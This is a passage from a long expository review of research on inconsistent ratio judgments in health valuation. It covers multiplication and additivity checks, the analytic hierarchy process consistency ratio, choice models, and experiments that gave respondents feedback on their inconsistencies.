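Anyone who values a treatment by the proportion of patients it cures will change their mind about its value when doctors merely reclassify the disease. Suppose a treatment cures 100 of the 1,000 people with a disease, and doctors then discover that all 100 have a subtype that affects only 200 people. The treatment now cures half of the patients with the subtype rather than a tenth of those with the disease, but it cures the same people, so its value should not have changed.

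Judging by proportion is sensible when the unit is unfamiliar, as with the distortion figures on audio equipment. Cunningham gives the example of a visitor who sees a 10,000-kronor banknote and concludes that one krona cannot be worth much. He suspects that people draw such inferences automatically, even when they know the inferences have no basis. He also doubts that any single law, whether based on range or magnitude, will hold everywhere, because the inference depends on the setting.

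Khalil (2024), in *Mental accounting, heuristics, and the second‐best*, defends the shoppers in the jacket problem more directly. He argues that they follow a heuristic and that the opportunity cost of time is not constant. An hour is worth more on some days than on others, but the two versions of the problem describe the same drive on the same shopping trip, so this defence works only if the value of the shopper's time depends on the calculator's price.

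### When three times the benefit is worth 20% more

In the jacket problem and the insurance experiment, the benefit stayed the same while its context changed. People also respond too little when the benefit itself changes, a tendency known as insensitivity to quantity.

In 1991, the UK Department of Transport commissioned a national survey to put a money value on preventing road injuries. *Valuing the Prevention of Non-fatal Road Injuries* (Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, 1995) reports that the survey's two main methods, willingness to pay and standard gambles, gave substantially different values. The willingness-to-pay answers also conflicted with each other. According to Baron, people would pay only 20% more on average for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the better device would prevent three times as many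 injuries.

In his round-number example, people would pay $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger one, which works out to $25 for each 1-in-100,000 reduction in the first case and $10 in the second. If 100,000 people bought the device, each such reduction would prevent one injury, so the value of preventing an injury would be $2.5 million or $1 million, depending on the case.

A regulator will often need a value for a different risk reduction, such as one smaller than 4 in 100,000. One way to get it is to draw a straight line through the two answers. The extra 8 in 100,000 added $20, or $2.50 for each 1 in 100,000. Going from 4 back to 0 takes $10 off the $100, so the line implies that people would pay $90 for a device that doesn't reduce the risk.

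Another way is to assume that the pattern repeats, so that each time the risk reduction falls to a third of its previous size, the price falls to five sixths of its previous level. The last two rows of the table extend this pattern to smaller risk reductions.

| Risk reduction per 100,000 | Willingness to pay | Value of each 1 in 100,000 | Value of preventing one injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $120.00 | $10.00 | $1.0 million |
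| 4 | $100.00 | $25.00 | $2.5 million |
| 1.33 | $83.33 | $62.50 | $6.3 million |
| 0.44 | $69.44 | $156.25 | $15.6 million |

Each step down multiplies the value of preventing an injury by 2.5, and there is no limit to the number of steps. A researcher could therefore get as high a value as they liked by asking about a small enough reduction. A confidence interval doesn't solve this problem, because surveying more people would narrow the uncertainty about what the public will pay for a reduction of 4 in 100,000 but would not show which row of the table to use.

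If people value extra safety less when they already have some, that value would have to fall tenfold to explain these figures. The first 4 in 100,000 of risk reduction would be worth $25 each and the next 8 only $2.50 each, even though they all prevent the same kind of injury. A tight budget could limit what people pay for the better device, but the difference between $100 and $120 is too small for that to affect most car owners.

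The same thing happens when the quantity is a probability. Baron describes a time trade-off study by Bruner in which people said how much of their life expectancy they would give up to avoid a prostate cancer treatment with a given chance of causing impotence. Their answers were about the same whether the chance was 40% or 80%. If someone would give up 10% of their remaining life in both cases, impotence is 25% as bad as death by the first answer (10% divided by 0.4) but 12.5% as bad by the second, so asking about the higher probability halves the estimated harm.

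Baron groups these results with importance weights that ignore the range and health judgments that change too little when the standard of comparison changes. All of them could come from a tendency to give the same answer whatever the question, but he leaves open whether they share a single cause. People can easily say that health matters more than money without thinking about how much of either is involved.

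One remedy is to have people supply the quantities themselves. A standard survey might ask how much tax someone would pay to prevent a 10% cut in the purchase of land for national parks. In a 1996 study, Baron and Greene instead asked people to name both an amount of tax and a percentage cut that they would find equally bad. This reduced insensitivity to quantity more than ordinary matching, in which the researcher fixes one of the two amounts. Researchers who keep the standard question can at least ask it about two or more quantities, because if they ask only about a 10% cut, they can't tell that the same person would have paid nearly as much to prevent a 3% cut.

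## Checking whether ratio judgments agree

A single answer can't show that someone gives nearly the same answer to every question, but three answers can, because any two of them imply what the third should be. This check often takes only one extra question, yet Baron and Ubel wrote in 2002 that medical researchers and practitioners almost never tested consistency in any way.

### Three questions and one score

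The analyst picks three increasingly severe conditions, such as one-eye blindness, total blindness and death, each starting from normal health. The middle condition should be clearly different in severity from the other two. If it is nearly as bad as the worst one, its share of the worst one's severity is close to 1, and multiplying by a number close to 1 tests very little.

Respondents compare the mildest condition with the middle one, the middle one with the worst, and the mildest with the worst. The questions should all have the same form. They should also be separated, because people who see all three together can multiply the first two answers to get the third, and the check then measures their arithmetic. Baron and Ubel mixed theirs in among 32 items, in a different random order for each person.

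In the notation used earlier, where A is normal health and B, C and D are the three conditions, the score is

score = log₁₀ [ J(AB/AD) ÷ ( J(AB/AC) × J(AC/AD) ) ]

A score of 0 means the answers agree. A positive score means the direct answer is higher than the product of the other two, and a score of 0.30 means it is twice as high.

The table applies this to answers that Baron and colleagues collected from 20 people, with combined blindness and deafness as the worst condition.

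| Form of question | One-eye blindness as a share of blindness | Blindness as a share of blindness and deafness | Product | Direct answer | Direct ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | 0.138 | 0.174 | 0.024 | 0.106 | 4.4 |
| Person trade-off | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| Person trade-off, right after magnitude estimation | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 2.8 |

With magnitude estimation, the direct answer is more than four times the product, which gives a score of 0.64. A health service that used the product would count curing one person of blindness and deafness as equal to curing 42 people of blindness in one eye, compared with nine people if it used the direct answer.

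These figures are averages across people, and averages can make a consistent group look inconsistent. Suppose half of a group answers 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the other half answers 0.3, 0.3 and 0.09. Everyone is consistent, because each person's first two answers multiply to the third, which is the direct answer. But the average direct answer is 0.05, while the averages of the other two answers multiply to 0.04. The analyst should therefore calculate a score for each person before averaging. Baron and colleagues did this and still found that the direct answers were reliably too high.

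The score needs a logarithm so that equal and opposite errors cancel. If half the errors make the ratio 5/4 and the other half make it 4/5, the plain ratios average 1.025, but their logarithms average zero.

The analyst should report both the signed average, which shows bias, and the absolute average, which also includes noise. Noise alone can produce a sizeable absolute score because it affects three answers. If the direct answer is 10% too high and the other two are each 10% too low, the score is 0.13.

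Baron and colleagues' experiment with 60 students shows how to use the two averages together. The figures are from before any training, and a positive sign again means the direct share was too high.

| Form of question | Signed average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|
| Analog scale | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.43 | 0.50 |

With magnitude estimation, most of the inconsistency went in one direction. On the analog scale, more of it cancelled out, as in the experiment described earlier where only 15% of people were perfectly consistent.

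### How large the gap is

The clearest estimate comes from Baron and Ubel's survey, in which 114 people compared paralysis of the legs, paralysis of the arms and legs, and death. They also answered matching questions about blindness and deafness, and the table combines the two sets.

| Comparison | Direct ratio judgment | Person trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Legs as a share of arms and legs | 0.56 | 0.63 |
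| Arms and legs as a share of death | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Legs as a share of death, asked directly | 0.47 | 0.49 |

When Baron and Ubel scored each person separately, the average score was 0.18, which means the direct answer was typically about 1.5 times the product. The gap did not differ reliably between the two forms of question, and it was about the same whether the intervals started from normal health or ended in death.

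A gap of this size can reverse a decision. Baron and Ubel imagine someone who thinks that curing 200 people of one-eye blindness is as good as curing 50 people of total blindness, and that curing those 50 is as good as saving 10 lives. Asked directly, the same person might say that the 200 cures are worth 18 lives. If a health service has to choose between the 200 cures and saving 14 lives, the direct judgment favours the cures, but the two-step comparison favours saving the lives.

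Other studies of person trade-offs have found similar inconsistencies. In *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses* (Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues, 2004), students compared four chronic health states and a fatal one. None of the 39 students in the analysis met even a minimal version of the requirement.

Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003) found the same problem in *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, where the patients differed in age instead of health. They asked 130 residents of York to imagine groups of people aged 5, 20, 35, 55 and 70, who would all die within days unless a treatment gave them five more years. Each resident ranked the ages, then made person trade-offs between their first, third and fifth choices. The extreme question compared the first with the fifth.

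| Size of the fixed group | When the extreme question came | Product | Direct answer | Direct ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | First | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.30 |
| 100 | Second | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | First | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | Second | 0.24 | 0.36 | 1.50 |

The average gap largely disappeared when Dolan and Tsuchiya excluded people who treated the first and fifth choices as no further apart than two neighbouring ones. Dolan and Tsuchiya suggest checking for such answers in future studies.

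Dropping these people was bound to shrink the gap. Each of them gave a direct share at least as large as one of the other two shares, and a product of two fractions is smaller than either fraction, so their direct answers were all above the product. The people who remained were not individually consistent either. In three of the four versions, about three quarters of them still gave a direct answer above the product.

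Judgments of physical sensations show the opposite pattern. *A theory of relative judgment* (Fagot, 1978) tested ratio consistency in nine published studies of sensations such as brightness, heaviness and the size of circles. Consistency failed in seven, and each time the direct answer was too low, with the product typically about a third higher. So there is no general law that the way people use numbers makes the direct answer too high.

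### What could cause it

An early explanation for the gap in person trade-offs was that people care about fairness. This could lead them to give similar answers whatever the conditions, which would make the direct answer too high.

Fairness may shape some answers, but it cannot be the main cause of the gap. The gap also appears when people judge only how bad a condition is, where fairness should not matter. It was largest with magnitude estimation, which involves no patients competing for treatment. Ubel and colleagues also found it with standard gambles. The gap in person trade-offs did not shrink when Baron and colleagues asked each trade-off question right after a magnitude estimate.

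Dolan and Tsuchiya suggest that people also look at the absolute difference between the two groups of patients. Giving up 900 people out of 1,000 may feel harder than giving up 90 out of 100, although the ratio is the same. Their results fit this idea, because the gap was wider with groups of 1,000. Schwarzinger and colleagues found no improvement when they raised the fixed number from 10 to 100, which also fits. However, this explanation cannot account for direct ratio judgments, which involve no groups to subtract.

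The habit of giving high numbers, which helps explain why different scales disagree, can put the direct answer below or above the product of the other two, depending on the question. Suppose someone thinks one-eye blindness is half as bad as blindness and blindness is half as bad as death, but inflates every number by a fifth. On a scale from 0 to 100, they give 60 instead of 50 for each of these comparisons, and 30 instead of 25 when comparing one-eye blindness directly with death. The first two answers multiply to 36%, so the direct answer is below the product. In magnitude estimation, where they say how many times worse the more serious condition is, they answer 2.4, 2.4 and 4.8 instead of 2, 2 and 4. Converted to shares, the direct answer is 0.21 and the product is 0.17, so the direct answer is above the product.

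Fagot's simplest correction for sensory judgments works the same way. It multiplies every true ratio by the same constant, so the product of two judged ratios contains the constant twice, while the direct judgment contains it only once. A single constant corrected three of the seven failures, and letting it vary with the larger of the two things compared corrected two more.

This habit could explain why the gap is wider with magnitude estimation than on the analog scale, but not why both scores are positive. If the habit were equally strong in both tasks, it would add 0.15 to the magnitude estimation score and subtract 0.15 from the analog score, leaving a gap of 0.28 in each that needs another explanation. A small gap on the analog scale also doesn't necessarily mean that the judgments are accurate. Baron and colleagues suspect that the scale's high numbers make it more consistent but less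 accurate.

Two other explanations predict the direction of the inconsistency. One is that people avoid the ends of a scale. Suppose someone's true answers are 50, 50 and 25, but they move each one halfway towards 50. The first two stay the same and the third, the direct answer, becomes 37.5. That is 1.5 times the product of the first two (50% of 50%, or 25%), which is close to what Baron and Ubel found.

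The other is that people adjust too little when the standard of comparison changes. Someone who has said that one-eye blindness is 50% as bad as total blindness might start from 50 when comparing one-eye blindness with death and stop halfway to 25, which again gives 37.5.

Baron and Ubel say that their procedure cannot separate insufficient adjustment from other explanations. Magnitude estimation is some evidence against the explanation that answers are pulled toward the middle of the scale, since a scale with no top has no obvious middle. None of these experiments gave each of the three questions to a different group, which would test whether people hold on to earlier answers, because nobody would have an earlier answer to start from.

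Dolan and Tsuchiya's results on question order don't settle whether the gap arises because people start from their previous answer. If it does, the gap should appear in either order, because the later answer would move towards the earlier one. The gap was the same in both orders with groups of 1,000, but it appeared in only one order with groups of 100.

Another possible cause is that people tend to judge a difference when asked for a ratio. *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1980) tested this idea on data from nine experiments. The two tasks produced nearly identical results even with plain numerals in *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals* (Rose and Birnbaum, 1975), where people divided a line to show either the ratio of two numbers or the difference between them.

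A textbook chapter, *Psychological Scaling with "Ratios" and "Differences"* (2016), illustrates the theory with the prestige of occupations. It models a "ratio" judgment as

answer = 2^(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the prestige of the two occupations, and each extra unit of difference doubles the answer. The fitted values are 4.15 for a physician, 3.41 for a college professor and 1.86 for a factory worker. The model therefore predicts that people will call a physician about 1.7 times as prestigious as a professor, a professor 2.9 times as prestigious as a factory worker, and a physician 4.9 times as prestigious as a factory worker.

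This model fits both the "ratio" and the "difference" judgments much better than one in which people actually calculate ratios, with a total squared error of 1.74 against 4.83. The ratio model can fit as well if it raises every true ratio to a power, but the best power is 9.73. People would then be reporting a physician as nearly five times as prestigious as a factory worker when the true difference was only 18%.

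The model's predictions also pass the consistency check, because 1.7 times 2.9 is 4.9. Multiplying powers of 2 adds the differences in their exponents, so the predictions always agree. Subtraction therefore explains the gap only if people convert differences into numbers in some other way. Subtraction is also a less likely cause in Baron and Ubel's survey, because they named both ends of every interval.

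### When the parts exceed the whole

Birnbaum's model shows that answers can multiply correctly even when people are not judging ratios. *What are we estimating* helps explain why with a general model that allows for two distortions, one in how strong each thing seems and another in how people turn the ratio between two things into a number. The multiplication check cannot detect the first, because someone with a distorted sense of severity can still report the resulting ratios accurately, and those ratios will multiply. It also misses the second if people report a power of the ratio, like the respondent described earlier who squares every answer.

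The additivity check can detect such answers with one more question. After judging the step from normal health to leg paralysis as a share of the step from normal health to death, the person also judges the step from leg paralysis to death.

In Baron and Ubel's survey the two shares added up to about 1.14 on average, instead of 1. The excess was reliable for both direct judgments and person trade-offs, whether or not the intervals included death. (The article's text puts the average excess at 0.28, but its tables show half that. The larger figure seems to be the sum of the excesses for the two forms of question.)

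Much of the excess came from people who judged two different intervals to be equal. For example, someone might say that the step from leg paralysis to death is as large as the step from normal health to death. The step from paralysis to death then has a share of 1, so the total exceeds 1 if the person thinks leg paralysis is bad at all. Such answers may express a moral principle about saving lives. Excluding them reduced the average excess from about 0.14 to 0.05 (from 0.28 to 0.11 in the text).

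A smaller excess remained in direct judgments, which fits Baron and Ubel's idea that differences seem larger near the starting point. In a second experiment with 68 people, the average shares added up to between 1.21 and 1.34. This time no reliable excess remained without the "equal" answers, but people gave so many of these that only about half the sample had enough other answers to test.

"Equal" answers had no such effect on the multiplication check. When Baron and Ubel left them out, the direct answer rose slightly, from 1.52 to 1.60 times the product. This is because someone who answers "equal" to all three questions passes the multiplication check, since 1 × 1 = 1, but fails the additivity check as badly as possible, with a total of 2.

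Conversely, people can pass the additivity check on two parts but fail the multiplication check. If they move every answer halfway towards 50%, true shares of 20% and 80% become 35% and 65%, which still add up to 100%. Dividing the interval into four equal parts would reveal the bias, because they would judge each part to be 37.5% of the whole, for a total of 150%. An analyst who can ask only a few questions should therefore use both checks.

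### A pass mark for many comparisons

Three items need only three comparisons, but ten items have 45 pairs and 120 possible sets of three. The analytic hierarchy process, in which people say how many times as important one item is as another, combines all of these into one number called the consistency ratio. The analyst puts the answers in a grid, with the items as both rows and columns, and calculates

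consistency index = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index ÷ random index

Here n is the number of items and λ is the grid's largest eigenvalue, which equals n when all the answers multiply correctly and is higher when they don't. The random index is the average consistency index of a very large number of grids filled with random answers. A consistency ratio of 0 means perfect agreement, and a ratio of 1 means the answers are no more consistent than random ones. A common rule of thumb is that ratios up to 0.1 are acceptable.

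With three items, λ depends only on x, the direct answer divided by the product:

λ = 1 + x^(1/3) + x^(−1/3)

*On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons* (2013) gives a simple case in which all three answers are 2. If the first item is twice as important as the second, and the second is twice as important as the third, the first should be four times as important as the third. The direct answer is 2, half of that, so x is 0.5, λ is 3.054 and the consistency index is 0.027. The random index for three items is usually 0.58, which gives a consistency ratio of 0.05.

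The table shows how tolerant the rule is.

| Size of the disagreement | Consistency ratio | Passes at 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (typical in Baron and Ubel's survey) | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 times | 0.05 | Yes |
| 2.8 times | 0.10 | Borderline |
| 4.4 times (magnitude estimates of blindness) | 0.22 | No |

A person can therefore pass with a direct answer more than twice as high as it should be. Csató (2018), in *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads*, proves that most inconsistency indices put sets of three comparisons in the same order, so switching among these indices would not change who looks most inconsistent, at least with three items. But the analyst still has to decide how much inconsistency to accept.

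The consistency ratio also doesn't show the direction of the error, because x and 1/x give the same result. A group whose direct answers are all too high can get the same average as a group whose errors go both ways. And someone who squares every true ratio gets a perfect score. Bernasconi (2011), in *A re-examination of the algebraic properties of the AHP*, similarly finds that the index is of limited use for judging the quality of a ratio scale.

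The method's answer scale can create inconsistency. It normally runs from 1 to 9, with fractions if the first item in a pair is less important. Someone who thinks item A is five times as important as item B, and B five times as important as C, would need to answer 25 when comparing A with C. The highest available answer is 9, which gives a consistency ratio of just over 0.1 even though the person's opinions are consistent.

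In *The effect of trial repetition and problem size on the consistency of decision making*, Bureš, Ponce and colleagues (2019) tested whether practice makes judgments more consistent. Students compared 3 to 10 criteria for choosing a car, such as price, colour and acceleration, and repeated the exercise twice. After the first round, the researchers explained inconsistency and asked the students to minimize it. Of the 198 students who enrolled, 107 completed everything correctly.

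From the first round to the third, the consistency index fell for grids of three to five criteria but rose for grids of six to ten, with the largest increase at ten. Knowing about inconsistency was apparently not enough to fix it when there were many comparisons.

Every student got the explanation, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of practice. The grids grew from three criteria to ten within each round, and the three rounds required 492 comparisons, so tiredness could explain the rise for larger grids. Bureš and colleagues suspect the cause is the 1-to-9 scale, which may be too coarse to distinguish so many criteria.

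Larger grids were less consistent by one measure but not by the other. The consistency index was higher with ten criteria than with three in every round. The consistency ratio, which adjusts for the number of items, was lower with ten in the first round and about the same in the other two. The raw index is therefore unreliable for comparing questionnaires of different lengths.

### Ratios that come from choices

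Researchers can also look for a ratio scale without asking anyone for a ratio. Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, showed people 20 abstract paintings in all 190 possible pairs and asked which of the two they liked better. They then tested the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of choosing one painting over another equal the ratio of their liking scores. (On a logarithmic scale, only the difference between the scores matters.)

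If the model is right, the odds must pass the multiplication check. In one set of three paintings, 123 people preferred the first to the second and 21 preferred the second, giving odds of 5.9. The second beat the third by 111 to 33, or 3.4. Multiplying these gives 19.7, close to the actual odds of 19.6 (137 to 7) for the first over the third. Not every set agrees so closely, but across all 190 pairs the deviations were no larger than chance would produce.

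Individual people were less consistent. On average, each person's choices were circular in 39 of the 1,140 sets of three paintings, meaning that they preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Random choices would have produced 285 circular sets on average.

The participants also rated each painting from −10 to 10, and these ratings closely followed the logarithm of the liking scores. Each doubling of a score added about 1.6 points to the ratings people gave before making their choices. A rating of 4 therefore does not mean twice as much liking as a rating of 2. As in Birnbaum's experiments, people's numbers seem to reflect differences rather than ratios.

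Kattner and Gast conclude that liking has a ratio scale and that people liked the most popular painting more than 16 times as much as the least popular one. The choices alone do not establish that figure, because it describes the odds of choosing one painting over the other, and a nearly unanimous group would produce high odds even if everyone had only a slight preference. If the true strength of liking were the square root of each score, people would like the most popular painting only about 4 times as much as the least popular one. A model that squared those strengths before comparing them would predict exactly the same choices.

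In a second experiment, with 196 people and 20 photographs of faces, the simple model did not fit the choices. It fitted once Kattner and Gast allowed for whether each face was male or female. The simple model also fitted when they analysed male and female participants' choices separately, although a poor fit is harder to detect in smaller groups. Men and women ranked the faces somewhat differently, so the original poor fit may have come partly from combining people with different tastes.

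## Giving people feedback on their inconsistencies

When someone's answers conflict, an analyst can correct the answers by calculation or show the person the conflict and ask them to revise. Decision analysts usually ask the person to revise. They expect people to be surer of some answers than others, so most people should be able to change the doubtful ones without giving up anything they firmly believe.

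Two sets of experiments tested this with people who had no training in decision analysis. In one procedure, an interviewer explained the conflict. In another, people clicked "Increase" or "Decrease" buttons and could not continue until their answers agreed. In the third, the screen showed a consistent set of numbers, which people could ignore.

### Explaining the conflict

In the second experiment by Baron and colleagues, 22 people marked health conditions on analog scales and made person trade-offs. After each task, an interviewer went through the answers with them. Suppose a person had rated blindness 60% as bad as being both blind and deaf, blindness in one eye 40% as bad as blindness, and blindness in one eye 35% as bad as being both blind and deaf. The interviewer would point out that 40% of 60% is 24%, not 35%, and that a health insurer would not know which figure to use. The interviewer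 then asked the person to make the numbers consistent, and asked whether they could do this while still giving their true opinions.

The interviewer also checked the spacing of the scale by asking which was greater, the difference between no impairment and blindness or the difference between blindness alone and blindness combined with deafness. Anyone who chose the second difference should have marked blindness below 50. People then redid the task with these points in mind, most of them only once.

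| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute inconsistency, analog scale | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Absolute inconsistency, person trade-off | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Average disagreement between the two methods (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.187 | 0.151 |

Each inconsistency score combines a check on blindness with one on deafness, so these scores can't be compared with scores for a single set of three conditions. Inconsistency fell by about three quarters on the analog scale and by more than half on the person trade-off, but disagreement between the methods fell by only about a fifth.

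The multiplication check does not seem to have caused the closer agreement. Agreement did not improve more for people whose ratios became more consistent, but it did for people who lowered their marks on the analog scale. Baron and colleagues think the spacing check may have led people to lower them. The spacing check's effect was small. The average marks for blindness and deafness added up to 104 before the feedback and 101 after it. They should add up to less than 100 if losing a second sense is worse than losing the first, as nearly everyone in the first experiment thought.

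The interviewers also caught misunderstandings. Another 31 people answered the same questions in writing, and the researchers had to exclude five of them because they consistently answered the person trade-offs backwards, giving a smaller number where the question called for a larger one. In the interviews, one correction was enough to fix this mistake.

Nobody in this experiment repeated the tasks without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

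### Feedback that carries over to another method

Baron and colleagues added a control group in their next experiment. Sixty students compared health conditions on analog scales and by magnitude estimation. One group then received an explanation of the conflicts in their analog scale answers, a second group received one about their magnitude estimates, and the control group received none. Everyone then used both methods again on different conditions. Students who had started with paralysis, for example, now judged blindness and deafness, so they could not succeed just by correcting their old numbers.

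The table shows each group's absolute inconsistency.

| Feedback on | Analog scale, before | Analog scale, after | Magnitude estimation, before | Magnitude estimation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog scale | 0.257 | 0.108 | 0.488 | 0.357 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.188 | 0.153 | 0.520 | 0.143 |
| Neither | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.477 | 0.604 |

Feedback on one method also reduced inconsistency in the other. Relative to the control group, feedback on magnitude estimation reduced inconsistency in magnitude estimates by 0.50, and feedback on the analog scale reduced it by 0.26. For analog scale answers, feedback on magnitude estimation reduced inconsistency about a third as much as feedback on the analog scale did.

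The evidence for this carry-over is weaker than the evidence for the direct effect. The carry-over was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the two feedback groups (p = 0.03), but in only one of the groups when they tested each separately. Nearly half of the carry-over effect comes from the control group becoming less consistent, which could easily have been chance.

The control group's results suggest that practice alone does not make people more consistent when the conditions change. But it is unclear whether the other students learned to judge the conditions more carefully or to multiply two of their answers to get the third. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether feedback improves judgments when people cannot do the check themselves. A study could test this by showing each question on its own screen after the feedback, in random order, so that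 people could not look back at their earlier answers.

### Requiring the answers to agree

Baron tested a stricter procedure online with 63 people, who compared cancer treatment side effects such as nausea and fatigue. Each screen had three questions. The table shows one set, paraphrased and with made-up answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How bad are 50 weeks of nausea, as a percentage of 100 weeks of nausea? | 50 |
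| How bad are 100 weeks of nausea, as a percentage of 100 weeks of nausea and fatigue? | 60 |
| How bad are 50 weeks of nausea, as a percentage of 100 weeks of nausea and fatigue? | 40 |

The last answer, the direct one, should equal the product of the other two, which is 30. Because the direct answer is too high, a "Decrease" button would appear next to it and "Increase" buttons next to the other two. Each click changed an answer by one point. People could click any combination of buttons or type new numbers, but they had to make the answers agree to the nearest whole number before moving on. Other screens used time trade-offs or standard gambles, or replaced the shorter duration with a 50% chance of the side effect.

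Everyone had to end up consistent, so their final consistency is no evidence that the procedure works. To judge the procedure, we need to look at which answers people changed. The person in the example could lower the direct answer from 40 to 30, making 50 weeks of nausea half as bad as 100 weeks, or keep it at 40 and raise the answer about duration from 50 to 66, making 50 weeks about two thirds as bad.

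Baron therefore divided the direct answer by the answer for the full 100 weeks, which should give 0.5 if half the time is half as bad. The average fell from 0.526 before the adjustment to 0.505 after it.

This improvement could have been an artifact. If the button next to the direct answer read "Decrease" more often than "Increase", even thoughtless clicking would have lowered the average ratio. Baron therefore analyzed the "Decrease" and "Increase" screens separately. The ratio fell by an average of 0.084 when people had to lower it, but rose by only 0.048 when they had to raise it. He concludes that people were not simply moving in whatever direction the buttons required.

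That check is helpful but not conclusive. Larger errors need larger corrections, and the errors on the "Decrease" screens may have been larger to begin with. The procedure also made the right correction the quickest one. A click on the direct answer closes the gap by a full point, while a click on either of the others closes it by only a fraction of a point, because the program multiplies those answers together. In the example, lowering the direct answer to 30 takes 10 clicks, while raising the answer about duration to 66 takes 16.

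There was also little to correct. The direct answers were only about 6% too high on average, probably because people can easily see that 50 weeks is half of 100.

Requiring agreement can also overrule people's real opinions. Baron's program rejected any direct answer that was not lower than both of the others. This rule makes sense for half a duration, but it would have rejected the answers of many respondents in the survey by Baron and Ubel, who judged two different intervals to be equal. A second experiment indicated that they meant it.

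### Suggesting consistent numbers

In his next experiment, Baron let people decide whether to become more consistent. Fifty-eight people compared conditions in sets of three, such as a splint on the index finger, on the hand and on the arm. They first answered each question on a separate screen, using time trade-offs and direct ratio judgments. Later they saw the three questions about each set together, next to their earlier answers, and answered them again. Half of these screens also showed a set of consistent numbers.

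To calculate the suggestions, call the conditions A, B and C, from mildest to worst. AB is the judged badness of A as a share of B, BC that of B as a share of C, and AC that of A as a share of C. The correction factor is

k = [AC ÷ (AB × BC)]^(1/3)

and the suggested answers are

AB × k, BC × k and AC ÷ k

The correction multiplies AB and BC each by a factor k and divides AC by k. The corrected AB times the corrected BC equals the corrected AC when k³ = AC ÷ (AB × BC), which is why the formula uses a cube root.

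Suppose someone answers 0.5 to all three questions. AC ÷ (AB × BC) is 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 2, and the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. Multiplying AB and BC by 1.26 and dividing AC by 1.26 gives suggested answers of 0.63, 0.63 and 0.40, which are consistent because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40.

The formula changes every answer by the same proportion, so it treats all three as equally reliable, but the person may be more sure of some than others. The answers about blindness at the start of the report were 20%, 50% and 30%, and the formula turns them into 29%, 72% and 21%. Someone who is sure that blindness is half as bad as death would have good reason to reject the 72%. The formula can also produce impossible numbers. Answers of 90%, 20% and 50% would make A 127% as bad as B, although A is the milder condition.

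The instructions asked people for their true judgment and told them that they did not have to repeat their earlier answers or make the new ones consistent. The table shows the average inconsistency at each stage.

| Method and measure | Separate screens | Together, no suggestions | Together, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off, signed | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Time trade-off, absolute | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
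| Direct judgment, signed | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Direct judgment, absolute | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

With time trade-offs, the typical direct answer was 1.9 times the product when the questions were on separate screens, 1.3 times when people answered them again side by side, and 1.1 times when they also saw suggestions. Most of the improvement in consistency therefore came without explicit feedback. Answering again side by side produced about three quarters of the total reduction in signed inconsistency for time trade-offs and four fifths for direct judgments. It produced roughly two thirds of the reduction in absolute inconsistency with both methods.

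People did not simply copy the suggestions. If they had, the absolute scores in the last column would have been close to zero, apart from rounding.

The experiment cannot show why the side-by-side screens helped, because people were also answering for the second time, could see all three questions at once and had their earlier answers in front of them. Screens with and without suggestions appeared in random order, so people may have learned from a suggestion on one screen and applied the lesson to a screen without one. This would make the side-by-side format look more effective than it is.

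Even so, the format is cheap and easy to use, so it is a sensible next step once people have answered the questions separately.

### Where nobody has tested this feedback

These experiments were small, and all of them concerned health. Each took a single session, so they cannot show whether the benefits would last even a week.

They also did not test feedback on holistic ratings. Baron expects such feedback to be difficult, because a trade-off inferred from ratings depends on many of them. If a person's 16 ratings of CD players imply a different value of time from their 16 ratings of televisions, no single rating can be identified as the source of the inconsistency.

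Feedback on range and magnitude effects is untested too, although it would be easy to design for matching questions. Baron's shoppers, for instance, valued an hour nearly twice as highly when buying a television as when buying a CD player. An interviewer could show each shopper their own two figures and ask them to settle on one or explain the difference. The same method could work for range effects if each person answered the same question twice, once with a narrow range and once with a wide one.

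### Prompts in pairwise-comparison software

Feedback is more common in the analytic hierarchy process, where people compare items in pairs. BPMSG's *AHP Online Calculator* (2013), for example, highlights the three most inconsistent answers and recommends a value for each. Users can adopt these values or keep their own.

A common way to find the worst answer is to compare each one with the ratio of the weights calculated from all the answers. This identifies the answer that fits worst with the rest, which may not be the one the person got wrong. *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) gives an example with five options, *a* to *e*. The person rates *a* half as good as *b*, and *b* equal to *e*, which implies that *a* is half as good as *e*. But the person directly rates *a* four times as good as *e*, which is eight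 times the implied ratio.

The calculated weights are 0.341 for *a*, 0.313 for *b* and 0.152 for *e*. Because *a* is weighted slightly higher than *b*, the answer that *a* is half as good as *b* fits the weights worst, and a program using this method would highlight it. But the person may instead have made a mistake when comparing *a* with *e*. A program might also highlight nothing, because the consistency ratio for all ten answers is 0.07, under the usual limit of 0.1.

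Ishizaka and Siraj warn that software may pressure people into changing an answer without explaining why it is inconsistent. They propose checking answers as people enter them. With five options, four well-chosen comparisons predict the other six, so a program can warn people as soon as an answer conflicts with earlier ones. Ishizaka and Siraj tested their method with simulations, not people. If people respond to early warnings by adjusting each new answer to fit the old ones, the new answers no longer provide an independent check on the old ones.

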